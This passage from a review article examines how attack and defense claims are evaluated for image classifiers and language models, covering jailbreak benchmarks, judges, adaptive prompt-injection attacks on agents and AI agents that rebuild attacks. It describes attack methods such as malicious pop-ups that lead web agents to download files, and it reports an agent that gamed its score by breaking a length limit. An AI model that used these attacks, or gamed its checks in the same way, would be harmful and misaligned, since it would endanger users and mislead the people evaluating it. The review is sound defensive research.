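Their own defense, TARO, shows how much the choice of gradient still matters. One version kept 88.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under PGD with EOT when the test used a one-step approximation of the purifier. It kept 71.09% under AutoAttack with EOT and gradients through the full process. The attacks differ too, so the gradients may not account for the whole drop.

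A stronger version, which also uses a model of typical adversarial changes, kept 87.50% accuracy in the second test. This is almost 14 points above the best model on RobustBench, which does not accept defenses of this kind. Wesego and Rooshenas checked for some of the known errors, for example by removing a step that blocks gradients inside the purifier, and accuracy barely changed. But the defense's inventors ran the attack themselves, on only 128 images, so the margin of error is about six points either way. Claims this large have usually failed under independent attack, so the figure is best treated as a loose upper bound until someone else has attacked the defense.

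## Reproducing claims about language models

Developers usually train large language models to refuse harmful requests. In a jailbreak, the user words such a request so that the model answers it anyway. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model reads while working for the user, such as an email or a web page. Papers on both report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal. Researchers hope for a high rate when they propose an attack and a low one when they propose a defense, so both kinds of claim need checking.

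Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, write the jailbreaker's task as

find P such that JUDGE( LLM(P), G ) = True

where G is the harmful goal, P is a prompt of any length and LLM(P) is the model's reply. Nothing here corresponds to ε. The attacker may rewrite the whole prompt, so limits usually apply to the number of queries or to the attacker's access to the model.

The formula also contains a judge, which determines whether a reply serves the goal G. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model, and two judges may give different verdicts on the same reply. Checking a classifier that labels a cat "dog" is simpler, because anyone can compare the answer with a label fixed in advance.

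Many papers report attacks on commercial models accessed through an interface, and the provider can change or withdraw the model at any time. An evaluator who measures a lower success rate a year later can't easily tell whether the paper was wrong or the model has changed. Even an unchanged model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may succeed once and fail the next time.

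As with image models, a failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, so the measured success rate is a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve.

### What HarmBench and JailbreakBench fix

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in ten earlier papers on automated attacks. Those papers had overlooked how many tokens of the reply the evaluator generates before judging it. Changing only this number moved the measured success rate by up to 30%. One possible reason is that a reply can begin by agreeing to the request and later turn into a refusal, which a short excerpt would miss.

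HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens and has the model always choose the likeliest next token, which removes most of the randomness. An attack first turns each harmful behavior y into N test prompts x₁ to x_N. The model f then replies with T tokens, and a classifier c gives each reply a 1 for success or a 0 for failure:

success rate = (1/N) Σ c( f_T(xᵢ), y )

HarmBench contains 510 behaviors, 110 of which include an image. Researchers may tune their methods on 100 of the behaviors and must keep the other 410 for the final test. Mazeika and colleagues trained the main classifier from Llama 2 13B, a model with public weights, because a closed model can change without warning or disappear within a year. The classifier counts an attack as successful if the model attempts the harmful behavior, even if it writes malicious code that doesn't work, because HarmBench is meant to measure the model's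 safety training and not its skill.

The first comparison tested 18 attacks on 33 models and defenses. Every attack did badly against at least one model, and no model resisted all of the attacks.

JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviors, but it publishes a fuller record of each attack in its collection, including the exact prompts, replies, verdicts and number of queries. Other researchers had often withheld their prompts. Anyone can apply a new judge to the stored replies, even after the provider has withdrawn the model. The benchmark also includes 100 harmless requests on matching topics, to catch defenses that refuse everything, and code for five defenses.

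Chao and colleagues standardized the requests, the judge and the defenses but not the attack, because a serious attack has to be adapted to the defense it targets. RobustBench standardizes the attack as well. Anyone can replay the stored prompts against a new defense, but this is a transfer attack, so a low success rate may only mean that nobody has yet adapted the prompts to that defense.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

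An earlier paper reported that translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time against GPT-4, and printed the beginning of a reply that seemed to contain bomb-making instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the result and got replies that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. The full replies contained nothing usable about explosives.

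The two findings may be compatible. The earlier paper counted any reply that was not a refusal as a success, so GPT-4 may well have given useless answers to 43% of the questions. Souly and colleagues failed to reproduce the harm that readers would infer from the 43%, but they do not offer a competing percentage.

Their own judge asks a language model whether the reply is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is, each on a scale from 1 to 5 that they convert to a scale from 0 to 1:

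score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A rambling answer might be rated 2 for being specific and 3 for being convincing. Those ratings convert to 0.25 and 0.5, which average to a score of 0.375. A judge that checks only for refusals would give the same answer the maximum score.

To test the judges, five paid labelers rated 1,361 replies from four models under 17 attacks. The table gives each judge's average score minus the human score, and the correlation between the judge's and the humans' rankings of the attacks for one of the models, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

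| Judge | Bias (scale 0 to 1) | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| Prompt from the PAIR attack paper | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, with GPT-4o-mini | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Searching for refusal phrases tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues explain this by showing that the attacks that best prevent refusals also tend to make the model less capable. They applied 37 attacks to requests for Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful questions even without an attack. The attacks that best prevented refusals on other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. GPT-4o's scores on harmless multiple-choice questions fell in the same way.

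StrongREJECT's advantage comes mostly from recognizing harmless replies. On replies that people rated at least slightly harmful, its average error was 0.196, compared with 0.212 for GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale. The margins of error overlap.

Chao and colleagues compared six judges on a different set of 200 replies to jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless examples. Three experts labelled the jailbreak replies and agreed with each other about 95% of the time.

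| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless replies called successes | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase rules | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

These error rates can change a published result considerably. Suppose a weak attack succeeds on 20 of 100 requests. The phrase rules would count about 18 of those successes and 51 false ones, giving a reported rate of about 70%. Even Llama 3 70B, the most accurate of the six judges, would overstate the rate, at about 28%.

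The HarmBench classifier had almost no bias in the first study but labeled more than a quarter of the harmless replies as successes in the second. Few of the attacks in the first study worked on the three safety-trained models, so many of the replies in that study were probably refusals that were easy to classify. The classifier also counts attempts as successes, which the experts in the second study may not have done. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on the replies it classifies and on the definition of success, so an evaluator has to check it on a sample of replies from the attack being tested.

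Judges become even less reliable when an attack uses their scores to improve. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write attacks and rewarded it with an automatic score. In one test, the model learned to repeat a string many times, which raised the score but gave no evidence about the defense. For this reason, the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

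### How Jailbreak Foundry rebuilds published attacks

Benchmarks soon become outdated because an engineer has to read each new paper and reimplement its attack. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave this work to a group of AI agents. Their system has a library of shared code, a pipeline that turns a paper into a working module for that library, and an evaluation harness that runs all the modules the same way.

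The library handles everything the attacks have in common, such as sending requests to models, retrying after errors and keeping logs. On average it supplies 82.5% of the code that an attack needs. The pipeline writes the rest:

1. A planner, based on Gemini 3 Pro, reads the paper and any official code. It writes a plan that lists each step, prompt template and setting.
2. A coder, based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, writes the module and tests that it runs.
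3. An auditor, based on GPT-5.1 Codex, compares the module with the plan line by line without running it. If anything is missing or different, the coder revises the module, for up to a fixed number of rounds.
4. The system runs the attack on the paper's own dataset and target model, with the paper's judge where possible, and compares the success rates.
5. If the new rate is more than 10 points below the published one, a longer-running agent, Claude Code, looks for the cause and makes one repair. The system keeps the repaired version unless it does worse.

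The auditor gives the plan priority over everything else, including the official code, so the audit can miss a mistake by the planner. The comparison in the fourth step partly guards against this.

Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks, 22 using official code and eight from their papers alone. Each took an average of 28.2 minutes to build. The reproduced success rates ranged from 16 points below the published ones to 20 points above, and were 0.26 points higher on average.

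That mean makes the copies look more exact than they are, because a copy that is 16 points too weak and one that is 16 points too strong average out to a perfect match. The mean absolute gap, which ignores the sign, was 5.7 points according to Fang and colleagues. Three of their printed gaps do not match the success rates printed beside them. Recalculating every gap from the rates leaves the mean at +0.26 and raises the mean absolute gap to 5.9. It also reveals a difference between the two groups:

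| Source of the reproduction | Attacks | Mean gap | Mean absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and official code | 22 | +2.0 | 6.2 |
| Paper alone | 8 | −4.5 | 5.2 |
| All | 30 | +0.26 | 5.9 |

The copies made from text alone tended to be too weak and the others slightly too strong, and the overall mean hides both tendencies.

The rule for second attempts also pushes the mean upwards. Six attacks got one, and their mean gap improved from −16.2 to −7.6 points. This raised the mean over all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points, from around −1.5. Four attacks ended more than 10 points above their published rates, and none of them got a second attempt, although a copy that is too strong may be just as unfaithful. The largest overshoot, 20 points for SATA-MLM, came partly from more persistent retries than in the original. This helps an evaluator who wants a strong attack, but the result no longer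 tests the published number.

Official code helped most with complicated attacks. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks both with and without it. The average success rate was 66.5% from the text alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. For GTA, the code raised the success rate by almost 49 points. Fang and colleagues chose the five attacks partly because some had large positive gaps, so the average benefit for other attacks may be smaller.

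Some of the remaining gaps may come from changes in the judges or the target models rather than from the copies. Three papers had relied on human judges, whom Fang and colleagues replaced with GPT-4o. Most of the target models were commercial and may have changed since the original experiments. The agents read the official code but did not run it, at least in the test that compared results with and without that code. Running it on the same day as the copy, against the same model, would have helped to distinguish a bad copy from a changed target.

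### The same attacks on one dataset with one judge

A faithful re-implementation confirms a number under the paper's own settings, but it doesn't make numbers from different papers comparable. FlipAttack's published rate of 100% and DeepInception's 41.6% were measured on different target models, so the difference may reflect the models more than the attacks.

Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with AdvBench as the only set of harmful requests and GPT-4o as the only judge. The average success rate was 78.8% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74.5% against GPT-4o, but 29.5% against GPT-5.1 and 9.1% against GPT-OSS-120B, a model with public weights.

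Individual attacks varied widely around these averages. Half of them never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, yet one succeeded 82% of the time. On GPT-5.1, success rates ranged from 0% to 94%. The TAP attack, which succeeded 86% of the time against GPT-4o in the matched reproduction, never succeeded against GPT-5.1. Even a carefully reproduced high success rate on the original target can therefore be useless for predicting how an attack will perform against a newer model. A developer who tests a model with only one or two of these attacks could reach very different conclusions about its robustness depending on which ones they choose.

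The standardized results are easier to compare, but the comparison is still not completely even. Each attack kept the number of attempts from its own paper, so attacks with more attempts had more chances to succeed. AdvBench is also repetitive. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520 prompts, so success on that one topic adds disproportionately to an attack's score. GPT-4o judges every result, so any bias in its judgments affects the whole comparison.

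### Twelve defenses against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues tested published defenses using an approach similar to that of the audits of image classifiers. They object that most developers had tested their defenses on a fixed list of old attack prompts, or with a general attack program that they had not adapted to the defense.

Their own attacks share a loop in which the attacker proposes some text, scores the result, keeps the best candidates and tries again. One version uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. Another uses evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per task. They used gradients on only one defense, because gradient attacks on text are still unreliable. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

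The table shows success rates for all twelve defenses. For the seven marked with an asterisk, Nasr and colleagues measured both rates themselves, using Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for assistants that use tools. A dash means the paper's text gives no rate for a fixed attack.

| Defense | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting* | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
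| Prompt Sandwiching* | Repeats the user's request at the end | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized safety instruction | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 2% (published) | 96% |
| Protect AI* | Filters suspicious text | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard* | Filters suspicious text | 26% | 94% |
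| PIGuard* | Filters suspicious text | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor* | Filters suspicious text | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Near 0% (published) | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON* | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 0% | 89% |

According to Nasr and colleagues, most of the twelve original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The fixed attack in the table is often a poor test of a defense. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded only 30% of the time with no defense, so its 28% success rate with Spotlighting is not evidence that the defense works.

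GPT-5 Mini is a more extreme case because the fixed attack never worked on it, with or without a defense. Even a useless defense would therefore have appeared perfect if tested on this model with that attack. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model and between 47% and 81% of the time when one of the defenses was added. Spotlighting gave the lowest rate, so it may offer this model some protection, although it gave Gemini almost none.

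PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but the assistant completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defense. A filter that blocks nearly half of the useful work will also block some attacks, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would still protect the assistant if tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

In the test of MELON with Llama 3.3 70B as the assistant, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defense and 95% of the time with a full description of it.

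Collectively, people were still better attackers than programs. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defense, while the automated search succeeded on 69%. This compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

The result of "twelve out of twelve" also depends on which defenses Nasr and colleagues chose. They left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen tasks. They point out that such designs suit only some tasks and make the assistant less useful. Still, the audit supports a conclusion about prompts, filters, secret checks and training on known attacks, but not about defenses that restrict what the assistant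 can do.

### Safeguards in models with public weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can train the model further until it stops refusing, without needing a clever prompt. Some defenses are designed to make the safeguards survive this training, and the researchers who design them have to choose which training runs to test.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes one such defense, TAR, and an unusually broad evaluation. The evaluation covers 26 attacks on safeguards for biological knowledge and 24 each for chemical weapons and cybersecurity, which vary in training data, learning rate and number of steps. Most of these attacks removed the older safeguards used for comparison. TAR did better, but its protection varied when the attacker trained only a small set of added weights, and it was weaker against some learning rates that its developers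 had not used while building it.

The 26 attacks are still a fixed list, and a real attacker can use one that is not on it. Researchers were already studying how to evaluate such durability by the end of 2024, when Qi and colleagues published *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a continuing crisis of reproducible evaluation in this area, because papers use different attacks, threat models and measures of success. It offers a shared toolkit and applies nine attacks to 21 models. A paper from May 2026 states its conclusion in its title, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

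### Defenses for agents that use the web

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested defenses for AI agents that click and type on websites. The attacker places a pop-up on a page and tries to make the agent download a file, enter login details or grant a permission. The researchers count an attack as successful if the logs of the local test site and of the agent's actions show that the agent did one of these things, so no judge is needed and anyone with the logs can recompute the result.

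They first used pages from an earlier benchmark, on which the pop-up openly states the malicious task. They then used new pages on which it looks like an ordinary notice, and finally pages that a language model had adapted to each defense in up to ten rounds. In the table, the first success rate is for an agent that sees a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields, and the second is for one that sees only the screenshot.

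| Defense | Older pages | New fixed pages | Adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% / 83% | 89% / 92% | – |
| WARD-2B, a detector | 0% / 0% | 87% / 92% | 92% / 96% |
| SnapGuard, a detector | 0% / 17% | 16% / 24% | 81% / 78% |
| DeAction, which checks each action | 0% / 33% | 70% / 61% | 74% / 88% |
| ICD, which adds examples to the prompt | 36% / 0% | 91% / 37% | 95% / 70% |

Across all the defenses, the adapted pages succeeded about 92% of the time with both kinds of agent, but the new fixed pages had averaged 81% with one kind and 78% with the other. WARD-2B had stopped every attack on the older pages but failed on the new fixed ones, which were not adapted to it. For most of these defenses, the original claim did not hold because the test pages were too similar to each other, and a second fixed set was enough to show this.

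SnapGuard is the clearest exception. It resisted the new fixed pages, but nearly all its alarms came from a check of the page's visual complexity. Once the attacker could change the page's appearance, SnapGuard's protection mostly disappeared.

Results on the older pages also depend heavily on how success is defined. A language-model judge found that the undefended agent with access to the page's elements tried to follow the malicious instruction in 98.8% of runs. It completed the attacker's task in only 35.1%, mainly because it could not manage tasks with several steps. HarmBench's rule would count the attempts as successes, although a victim would care more about how often the agent completed the task.

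The study has limits as a re-evaluation of the published defenses. Zhang and colleagues replaced the model inside DeAction with a different one, Qwen3-VL-8B, and the original might have done better. They also used the same small model as both the agent and the attacker. The adapted pages worked on two other agents more than 80% of the time, but this test included only pages that had already succeeded.

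They also trained WARD-2B on their own attack pages, which reduced the attacks' success rate to zero. But the retrained model flagged 77% of harmless pop-ups for one agent and 39% for the other. The zero success rate also has the same weakness as the claims they had just refuted, because they tested the retrained model only on the fixed set of pages.

### Comparison with image classifiers

Developers of language-model defenses have repeated the main mistake of the image literature by testing against attacks that are not adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider current practice worse than that of image researchers a decade ago. Measured robustness fell at least as much in the audits of language-model defenses as in those of image defenses, and in both fields the auditors chose defenses that they expected to be able to test.

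Evaluators have weaker tools for text than for images. PGD is fast and reliable enough that a competent person can run a serious first test of most image classifiers in an afternoon. No automatic attack on language models is equally dependable, and a few hundred motivated people may still break a defense that survives one. Others can also easily confirm an adversarial image by measuring the change and running the classifier. Confirming a jailbreak requires a reliable way to judge the output and a model that is still available, so exaggerated claims about attacks are a bigger problem for language models than they were for image classifiers.

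Adversarial training was the most successful defense in the image audits, but it has not yet had an equally clear success with text. Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure of the three trained defenses in their study to training on attacks prepared in advance. Mazeika and colleagues instead updated the attacks while a language model was training, as is done with images. GCG, the gradient-based attack used in that training, then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, the model against which attacks had the lowest average success rate. The improvement was smaller against attacks that work differently from GCG. For images, ε defines all the changes that training has to cover, but nobody has found a comparable way to define everything an attacker might write.

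## Having AI agents do the re-implementation and the attack

An evaluator checking a defense may have to repair old code, find a usable gradient and write a new attack, and few people have time to do this for every paper. AI agents can now attempt this work. An agent is a language model that can read and write files, run programs and choose its next action based on the output. Fang and colleagues used agents to rebuild published attacks on language models. For image classifiers, the main evidence comes from AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark in which Carlini and colleagues gave agents the code of published defenses and counted how many the agents could break.

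### Choosing the defenses

Carlini and colleagues started with almost every paper posted to the preprint server arXiv in ten years and narrowed the collection in stages:

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| All papers | 612,495 |
| A simple statistical classifier selects those on adversarial machine learning | about 10,000 |
| GPT-4o selects possible defenses | 1,652 |
| People select clearly relevant, diverse defenses with public code | 211 |
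| People get the code to run | 46 |

The benchmark's selection process let GPT-4o include many irrelevant papers so that it would miss few defenses. The next stage kept only one or a few variants of adversarial training, because dozens of them differ in ways that matter for training but not for an attack. The benchmark therefore covers a wide range of mechanisms and does not represent the typical defense paper.

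Most of the 211 papers were excluded at the last stage, after a few hours of manual effort on each, because the code needed outdated libraries, such as TensorFlow 0.11, or came without instructions for installing it or training a new model. Often the only obstacle was setting up a Python environment with the right packages. Carlini and colleagues caution that they "are not claiming these papers are incorrect". The excluded defenses remain untested, and their absence probably makes the benchmark easier than a random sample of the 211 would be.

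The 46 papers gave 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defenses and other researchers had re-implemented some of the defenses. Several of the original authors helped get their defenses working correctly. Carlini and colleagues then added the 24 simplified defenses from the self-study course, for a total of 75.

### What the agent has to do

The agent receives the defense's source code, a working program that classifies images with it, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It may also receive the paper describing the defense, but in early tests this did not help and sometimes made the results worse. The agents usually got stuck before the paper could have been useful.

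The agent must return altered versions of the 1,000 images. No pixel may change by more than 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, or 0.3 on MNIST. The agent can use any amount of compute and fail any number of times. The evaluator runs the defense on the returned images and measures its accuracy, so scoring doesn't require a judge.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the accuracy each defense retains under attack. Their headline percentages use a simpler rule, which counts a defense as broken if the attack reduces its accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered images. A defense that classifies 86% of unaltered images correctly counts as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below 43%.

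Under this rule, even a perfect agent could not score 100%. The benchmark's copy of TRADES has a clean accuracy of 85.4%, so an attack would have to bring it below 42.7% to succeed, but Pang and colleagues measured more than 50% accuracy for their own TRADES models under AutoAttack. The best agent reduced the copy's accuracy to 57.2%, which is respectable for a simple attack but counts as a failure.

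Carlini and colleagues split the work into four steps, which the agent has to complete in order:

1. Rewrite the defense as a function that takes an image as an array of numbers and returns a probability for each class.
2. Make this function differentiable, replacing any part that blocks the gradient.
3. Run FGSM, the single-step attack, to find out whether the gradient points in a useful direction.
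4. Extend FGSM to an iterative attack such as PGD and return the resulting images.

This division made a large difference. When Carlini and colleagues gave three language models the paper and the code and asked for an attack, none of the models broke any defense, even in eight attempts. When each model could run its program and correct the errors up to 30 times, the models broke three different defenses between them. Agent frameworks built for other programming tasks did not do much better.

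### Where the agents got stuck

The March 2025 version of the paper reports how many of the 51 real implementations each agent brought through each step:

| Step completed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working function | 15 | 31 | 18 |
| Differentiable function | 12 | 22 | 14 |
| Successful FGSM | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| Successful PGD | 6 | 11 | 3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent on real code, failed on 40 implementations. Half of those failures came at the first step, before it had a gradient. Many defenses alter the image with ordinary Python code that is hard to convert into array operations. With some randomized defenses, the agent wrote a correct function but rejected it because the outputs did not exactly match the original's, even though the original's own outputs differ between runs.

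When the agent got stuck at the second step, it was usually because a component had no obvious differentiable substitute. Some of the substitutes it tried were useless. In one case, it wrapped the whole operation in a block with an invented gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. If a masked gradient remained after the third step and then sent PGD in the wrong direction, the agent never found the right fix.

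No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for TensorFlow 1, an old version of the library, because the agents kept calling functions that do not exist in it. If all 16 belong to the real set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the other 35 defenses in that set, or 31%.

More reasoning did not help. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini broke fewer real defenses than either Claude model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse with its reasoning mode switched on. Letting o3-mini advise Claude 3.5 Sonnet after every five actions also lowered the success rate. Carlini and colleagues suspect that reasoning models need a differently designed agent, so these results may be weak evidence of what the models can do.

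Several defenses in the benchmark had already been through an audit, which allows a rough comparison with human experts. The table shows the lowest accuracy that any agent reached in March 2025:

| Defense | No attack | Best agent | Attack written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 85.0% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Purifier with a self-supervised objective | 86.5% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| Stable differential equation | 94.4% | 90.9% | 52.2% |
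| Purifier with a generative model | 85.3% | 85.5% | 33.7% |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | 85.2% | 83.7% | 10.9% |

The agents and the experts did not necessarily attack the same trained networks, so small differences between their results mean little. On the first two defenses, the agents came close to the experts. On k-Winners-Take-All, they also did much better than AutoAttack had. On the last three defenses, the agents' attacks had almost no effect, and the slight rise in accuracy on one of them is a sign that the attack did not work.

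These results qualify the claim of Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Early-2025 agents could sometimes adapt a standard attack to unfamiliar code, but they rarely worked out why an attack had failed. In 2021, Yao, Bielik and colleagues proposed a method that avoided the need to diagnose failures, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They observed that hand-written adaptive attacks consist of reusable building blocks, and proposed searching over combinations of them. The search is limited to the blocks that people supply, while an agent can write new code.

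Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $0.51 per defense and o1 about $3.74, so a run over all 75 defenses cost about $40 with Sonnet and about $280 with o1. At these prices, an evaluator can afford to try an agent on every new defense, even if the agent usually fails.

### Simplified code as a test of ability

The conference version of the paper, from July 2025, adds a newer model, Claude Opus 4, and an ensemble of several agents. The table combines its results, as Carlini and colleagues summarize them, with those from March:

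| Agent | Version | Real defenses broken | Simplified defenses broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest ensemble | July | 37% | 87% |

The March paper gives inconsistent figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real code, with 6 out of 51 (12%) in the text and 9 out of 51 (18%) in a caption. Both are far below 75%.

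On simplified code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 differ by only four percentage points, which is one defense out of 24. On real code, Opus 4 broke more than twice as many defenses as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A comparison using only the simplified re-implementations would have missed most of this improvement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on simplified code and better on real code, but each difference is only five defenses and could be due to chance.

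A simplified re-implementation removes the work on which the agents failed most often. An agent's results on one therefore poorly predict whether it can check a newly published defense, because the evaluator will have to start from that defense's original released code.

Part of the gap also arises because the real set includes TRADES and other defenses that no known attack can bring below half of their clean accuracy, while at least one agent broke 20 of the 24 simplified defenses. But removing ten defenses like TRADES from the real set would raise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 21% to 27%, so the scoring rule can explain only a small part of the gap.

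### Published attacks in the training data

Published attacks had already broken many defenses in the benchmark, and the language models may have seen the attack papers, or even the code, during training. The benchmark includes three versions of Sabre. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of one from 99.8% to 3.1% and of another from 87.9% to 18.6%. It may have found the faults itself or learned about them from Carlini's 2024 paper. The simplified defenses have the same problem, because the self-study course has been public since 2020.

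In early 2025, Carlini and colleagues gave two reasons not to worry much about agents remembering published attacks. The success rates were low, so any remembered attacks had not helped the agents enough for them to do well. And putting the published attack paper directly into the model's context did not raise the success rate significantly.

Both arguments depend on the weakness of the models at the time. An agent that can turn an attack paper into working code would benefit from having read the paper, so a high score by a newer agent would be harder to interpret. Carlini and colleagues suggest updating the benchmark with newly published defenses. Evaluators can also check the agents' logs for signs of recall. The web page *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* lists these logs for each defense and model.

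Contamination makes an agent's score a less reliable measure of its ability, but a successful attack still shows that the defense is broken. If the altered images stay within the budget and the model misclassifies them, it doesn't matter whether the agent invented the attack or remembered it. But an evaluator who runs the same agent on a new defense, expecting it to break most weak ones, may take its failure as evidence of robustness when the agent merely had no published attack to copy.

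### What newer agents can do

The newest published results on AutoAdvExBench come from mid-2025 models, and agents have become much stronger since then. *CORE-Bench Hard* is the best available measure of their progress at getting research code to run. It gives an agent only the code and data of a published paper, and the agent has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent on real defenses in March 2025, scored at most 38%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% in late 2025.

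The benchmark's developers then checked the remaining answers by hand and raised that score to 95%. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of tiny rounding differences, and others because the agent had used a different but valid method. The developers also removed one task because the paper's data was no longer online. The same model had scored only 42% in their own agent framework, compared with 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent may therefore fail to reproduce a paper because of the software around the model.

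CORE-Bench covers computer science, social science and medicine, and its tasks are easier than many real reproductions. Its code runs in less than 45 minutes, whereas retraining a robust network can take days, and agents have to reproduce only some of each paper's results. Still, outdated packages and missing instructions kept the code for most of the 211 defense papers from running, and agents now deal with such problems far better. They could probably run many of the papers that Carlini and colleagues could not.

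After getting a defense to run, an agent still has to attack it, and nobody seems to have published a test of 2026 agents on AutoAdvExBench. The 37% from July 2025 is best read as a minimum for what agents can do now. Attack research is also speeding up. In *Claudini* (2026), agents started with more than 30 earlier attack implementations and produced stronger ones, so a fixed set of attacks is likely to go out of date faster than before.

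### What people still have to decide

In AutoAdvExBench, people had already done much of the checking that the code matched the published defenses. They chose the implementations, got them running and supplied a correct program for classifying images. An evaluator who asks an agent to rebuild a defense from its paper has no such program and must decide whether the new code implements the defense faithfully.

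An agent can measure the re-implementation's clean accuracy, repeat the original attack and compare both results with the paper's. But if it is told to match the paper's numbers, it may change settings until they agree, and the match is then weak evidence that the code is faithful. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tests agents for a similar weakness, using prompts that encourage them to prioritize matching the published results over running the supplied code faithfully. One precaution is to withhold the published accuracy until the agent has finished the re-implementation, although the agent may remember it from training.

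An evaluator has to judge whether other differences between the copy and the original matter. A newer library version may be harmless, but a different weight decay may affect the result. The CORE-Bench developers had to make a similar judgment when they read the agent's answers to decide which unexpected results were still correct. A plausible result from an agent doesn't make this review unnecessary, since Carlini's faulty copy of stochastic activation pruning went uncorrected for more than two years.

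Someone must also check a successful attack against the threat model. A short program can check that every pixel stays within ε, but someone has to check that ε matches the paper's claim. AutoAdvExBench applies the same budgets to every defense on a given dataset. If a paper claims robustness only at a smaller budget, or only in the ℓ2 norm, an agent can break its defense under the benchmark's rules without refuting the paper's claim. For a detector, the evaluator must decide whether a misclassified image counts as a successful attack if the detector rejects it.

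Agents working towards a score also have an incentive to break the rules. In one *Claudini* run, an agent that had run out of real improvements began exceeding the fixed limit on the length of the attack text. Its score on the development task improved greatly, but the gain did not carry over to new targets. An evaluator can guard against this by writing down the paper's exact claim before starting the agent, keeping the scoring code where the agent cannot change it, and running the images the agent returns through the paper's own checkpoint.

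## Publishing the results, settling disputes and keeping the collection usable

After an attack succeeds, other people must be able to confirm the result. The defense's inventors will look for mistakes in it, and readers who know neither side need evidence they can check themselves.

### What to publish

The altered inputs are the most useful evidence. A third party can compare each altered image with the original from the public test set, confirm that no pixel value has changed by more than ε, and run the defense on the altered version. This takes a few lines of code and doesn't require trusting the attack. The images are also easy to share, since altered versions of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take up about 31 megabytes at one byte per value.

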